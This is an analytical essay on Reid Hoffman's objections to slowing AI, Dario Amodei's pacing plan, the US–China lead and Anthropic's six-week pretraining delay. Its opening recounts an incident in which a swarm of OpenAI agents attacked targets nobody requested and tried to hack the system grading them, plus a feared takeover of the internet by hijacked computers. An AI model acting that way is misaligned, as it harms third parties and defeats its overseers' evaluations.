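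Amodei had changed his mind about the pace for two reasons. Since roughly that summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its own successors. And in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so this was the sort of survivable failure Hoffman expects developers to learn from. But Amodei thought that a more capable swarm, just as misaligned, could have caused catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

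His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts get access like an employee's to each frontier company, check that it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because it is legally difficult for competitors to arrange alone.
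- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that pacing means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and having outsiders confirm this, and that it "does not mean halting model training". He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

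Much of Hoffman's case against the pause letter does not apply to this proposal. Developers would keep building and learning, evaluators would check what companies did, and the time gained would have a purpose. Amodei also recognizes the harm delay can do. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. On the earlier assumptions, a two-year delay would lead to 12 million deaths, and it would save as many lives as it lost if it cut the risk by 0.15 percentage points. Hoffman's question about who would comply still matters, because one company can take only the first step on its own.

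Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing makes the dangers worse but questioned whether the industry should police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Hoffman tends to treat the race as fixed, but Karpf denied that anything about AI's future is inevitable, since regulation changes what companies find profitable.

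### "AI for All Americans"

In a response published on 16 September, Hoffman called Amodei's plan "a serious attempt to reconcile technological leadership with safety" and welcomed Sam Altman's support for pacing and independent evaluators. But he complained that an agreement on pace would not settle how the benefits reach ordinary Americans. If companies and governments can negotiate when AI is safe enough to advance, he wrote, they can also negotiate how it will improve people's lives. He wanted the country to pursue broad prosperity and American leadership in AI together, while keeping people safe, and thought the next 36 months would be crucial.

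He criticised accelerationists more harshly than he had when he called himself one. He wrote that they rarely offer to pay the costs of the transition themselves and have little to offer a worker who loses a job in 2027. His main example was data centres. He thought a town was right to reject a developer that wants a thirty-year tax break and a confidentiality agreement and leaves residents to pay for new power lines. But a town that blocks every project gives up tax revenue and jobs, and the computing power goes elsewhere. Hoffman wanted local governments to bargain hard and in public, and communities to make the decision.

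According to a summary by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, *Сооснователь LinkedIn призвал власти сосредоточиться на пользе ИИ* (2026), Hoffman discussed the same themes in an interview with The Washington Post. He suggested free AI assistants to help Americans with health, education and legal questions, and wanted data-centre deals to include legally binding benefits such as lower electricity bills and guaranteed jobs. He also called for a more balanced approach to the question of slowing AI down, since the technology that helps people mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons can also strengthen defences and speed up vaccine development.

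These proposals address a real grievance, but they have little to do with the risk of extinction. A free legal assistant makes people more receptive to AI without making AI easier to control. Widely shared benefits might also weaken public support for slowing down, because more people would lose something if development slowed.

In the essay, Hoffman still rejected an absolute moratorium. He thought it depended on unrealistic global cooperation and would shift power to less accountable developers, including those in China. Amodei's third step also requires rival governments to cooperate, though Amodei presents it as something to attempt and verify, and the first step can go ahead without it. Hoffman did not say whether he thought the third step was realistic, or what limit on the rate of progress he would accept.

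That omission makes his remarks in December difficult to interpret. Lichtenberg summarized Hoffman's position as "still doesn't want anyone to slow down", less than three months after Hoffman had applauded a plan to slow down. The two positions are compatible if he supports outside evaluators and shared safety standards and objected in December only to slowing down in the hope of foresight. But on stage he spoke about slowing down in general and made no exception for the kind of pacing he had praised. His support for evaluators looks firmer than his support for a slower pace. A clearer test would be whether he backs a specific limit that would delay a model from a company he has invested in.

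## His argument that slowing down helps China

Hoffman's remaining objection to a slowdown is about who would lead afterwards. In his September 2026 essay, Hoffman wrote that an absolute moratorium by well-intentioned people would shift power over AI "toward less accountable hands". He named China among the hostile nations that would gain influence over systems Americans will depend on. The argument has four steps:

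1. The developers who heed a call to stop are the more responsible ones.
2. Other developers carry on.
3. The lead passes to those who carried on.
4. The new leaders' values and interests then shape the technology.

Hoffman's argument about China applies his point about who obeys a pause letter to countries as well as companies. In 2023 he told Greenberg that the developers who care about safety should lead. In January 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that he had spent "the last couple years" describing an economic race with the Chinese. People often replied that he was speaking as an industrialist who wanted to keep investing fast. He said he meant it for society as well as for his industry.

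### DeepSeek as evidence

Hoffman's talk at the Council came days after the Chinese company DeepSeek startled investors with a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost very little to train. He told Goldman (2025), in *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI*, that DeepSeek showed how strong China's talent was and why America had to stay at the forefront. At the Council he brought up the Chinese censorship in DeepSeek's own service and asked which technologies people wanted "to be setting the standard for the world".

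In the same two interviews he said that DeepSeek had probably needed access to a larger model, and he told Goldman that the model was ChatGPT. He expected to see much more distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. He also thought the reported cost covered only the last training run, not the experiments before it.

If he is right about distillation, DeepSeek is weaker evidence for his argument than it looks, because a developer that learns from the leader's models can follow closely but has less to learn from when the leader stops. Hoffman told the Council that Chinese developers were following the companies with the most computing power and badly wanted that much themselves.

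### Cooperation, competition and chips

Hoffman does not want pure rivalry with China. A Wall Street Journal podcast from the time of *Superagency* is titled *Reid Hoffman Says AI Isn’t an ‘Arms Race,’ but America Needs to Win*. In March 2025 he discussed with Robert Wright his idea of "co-opetition" with China, a mix of cooperation and competition, according to the chapter list of Wright (2025), *Reid Hoffman's p(bloom)*. He had also told the Council that autonomous weapons would need something like the Geneva conventions, which would do little good unless China joined.

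If AI is an economic race, a country that falls a few months behind loses sales but should be able to catch up. Hoffman's 2026 essay suggests that more is at stake by comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution, after which societies without the new technology had to live with decisions made elsewhere. But those societies were decades behind. For a six-month delay to matter as much, AI would have to give its first owner a lasting advantage very quickly. That would make AI development closer to an arms race, which Hoffman says it is not.

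His conversation with Wright also covered American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, which the chapter list calls the "US chip war on China". At the Council he said these controls slow China's progress but don't stop it. He thought they had also pushed Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently, and that Americans could learn from that.

The controls affect the size of the American lead, which determines how long America could pause without falling behind. Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking a safety agreement with China. Chinese officials object to them, so although the controls make a unilateral pause safer, they may also make a joint pause harder to negotiate.

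### What a six-month pause does to the lead

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago a publicly available proprietary model first matched the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's weights were released in November. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models lagged by about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

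These figures compare publicly available models, and laboratories on either side may have better ones that they haven't released. Amodei estimates a larger American lead. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes him as writing that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The table shows where American developers would stand relative to China at the end of a six-month pause if they all stopped, starting with a lead of either three or nine months.

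| What the Chinese developers do | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at their own speed | China leads by 3 months | US leads by 3 months |
| Advance only by copying | Level | US leads by 3 months |
| Stop as well | US leads by 3 months | US leads by 9 months |

Hoffman's third step holds only in the top left case, where the pause is longer than the lead and the rival doesn't need the leader. Real developers probably fall between the first two rows. If Chinese developers closed a three-month gap and then worked at only a third of their normal speed because they had nothing new to copy, they would finish one month ahead.

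If both sides stop, the size of the lead also determines how quickly inspectors must detect a violation. If China secretly restarted, a country with a three-month lead would stay ahead as long as it noticed and restarted within three months.

The table counts every month of progress equally, which may understate the downside of a pause. AI now speeds up the research that produces better AI, so a developer three months ahead may be able to widen its lead, and giving up those months could be a greater loss than it would have been in 2023.

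### Whether the leader's values matter

The first and last steps of the argument, which are about responsibility and values, are most convincing when applied to misuse and political power. A government that leads in AI could use it for censorship, surveillance or weapons, so it matters a great deal which government leads.

Hoffman's argument is less convincing for loss of control. If nobody can correct a system, it won't serve American values just because Americans built it. Hoffman therefore has to show that American developers would be more careful, and the evidence for that is mixed. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. But Xi could say this without changing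 any policy, and Chinese companies publish powerful models that they can't recall.

Whether a pause is worth the risk of losing the lead depends heavily on how much more careful the leader is than its rival. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, imagined that things have an 80 percent chance of going right if the most careful company builds advanced AI quickly and a 60 percent chance if a rival does. Suppose a pause would raise the careful company's figure to 85 percent if it kept its lead. The pause would then be worth the risk only if the chance of losing the lead were below 20 percent. If the rival's figure were 78 percent instead of 60, the pause would be worth it with up to a 71 percent chance of losing the lead.

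Hoffman wants American technology to set the world's standard, but many foreign developers will build on models they can download and adapt, and China already leads in those even without a pause in AI development. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further behind than China's Kimi. Hoffman's wariness of releasing such models is reasonable, but acting on it would leave more of this market to China.

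### Alexander and Irving on stopping alone

In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander made a similar case to people who fear AI far more than Hoffman does. His essay *Against SURA* argued against a strategy he named "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes him as saying that the strategy's supporters believe companies worried about alignment must stop, their worried employees must quit, and worried countries must restrict AI, whether or not others do the same.

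Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but doubts that it will happen. He thinks a large share of the futures in which humanity survives come from Plan C, which covers everything else. In one version of Plan C, the careful companies get as far ahead as they can and then use their lead to work on safety. If only those companies stop, no careful company will have a lead to use. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reports that Alexander later said his second choice, after a pause that includes governments, was for the most safety-minded companies to agree among themselves to pause. He shares Hoffman's fear about who would take over if the careful companies stopped, but he would much rather have the coordinated pause that Hoffman dismisses.

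In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of the idea. Irving proposed that a leading company stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale capabilities research, and move the staff to alignment and products. The company would resume training if its rivals did not follow. It could define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else.

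This answers much of Hoffman's objection, because it limits how much the company can lose. If a developer with a three-month lead pauses for two months and no other developer joins it, it still leads by a month.

Irving also denied that it is easier to get companies to promise that they will stop if their rivals do. Such a promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do. His own plan has some of the same trouble, since the company must judge whether its rivals have paused before it decides to resume, though a fixed end date would help.

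In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objected that the reasoning behind Plan C amounts to the cruder view that America should race to dominate: AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should build it first. Hoffman's argument has the same form, and anyone can make it. A Chinese developer who thinks Americans are reckless has the same reason to speed up, and if both sides do, neither gains the time that was supposed to make its lead useful.

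### Whether China would agree to slow down

If both countries paused, neither would gain on the other, so Hoffman's argument against a joint pause is instead that the necessary cooperation is "unrealistic". Recent Chinese statements give some evidence on whether it is.

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published 青原's essay on the global governance of AI, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). 青原 wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. 青原 added that no country could handle such risks alone. *Qiushi* repeated the warning on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

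The essay doesn't propose a halt, though, or any limit on training. It blames unilateral export controls for destroying the trust that joint risk assessments would need. It also opposes a single model of regulation for all countries and recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. A country that is behind would benefit from sharing and from an end to chip controls, so its authors may be sincere about the danger and still want terms that help China catch up.

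At the Washington summit, the two governments agreed to something more modest, a channel for handling AI incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the association AI Safety Connect, agreed with Hoffman that countries have little reason to slow down alone if one power refuses to be bound. In the same interview, published in China (张, 2026, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*), he concluded that the United States and China should agree on shared limits for loss of control and misuse, beginning with monitoring and responding to incidents.

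Hoffman is right that a verified halt is not close. But a hotline and a public warning from the party's own journal are more than he could have pointed to in 2023. Negotiators can test his forecast that a halt is "unrealistic" by trying to negotiate one.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. He still rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

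Anthropic held up one training run while the rest of its research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

So a company that delays one training run gives the world very little extra time and China very little advantage. Even if a Chinese developer gained all three days, that would be about 3 percent of the lead Raschka measured. Better security could do much more than those three days to protect Anthropic's lead, since a rival that stole the weights of its best model would close the gap at once.

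Hoffman's argument applies more strongly to longer delays. Amodei proposed legally requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. Lifland estimated that this would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. If only American companies had to wait, the delay could use up a three-month lead over China, though perhaps not the longer lead Amodei estimated.

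Lifland draws a different conclusion from Hoffman's. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, followed by a determined attempt to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, America would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

For that to work, Chinese officials would have to believe the pause was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders in California can't easily rule that out, and officials in Beijing have even less information.
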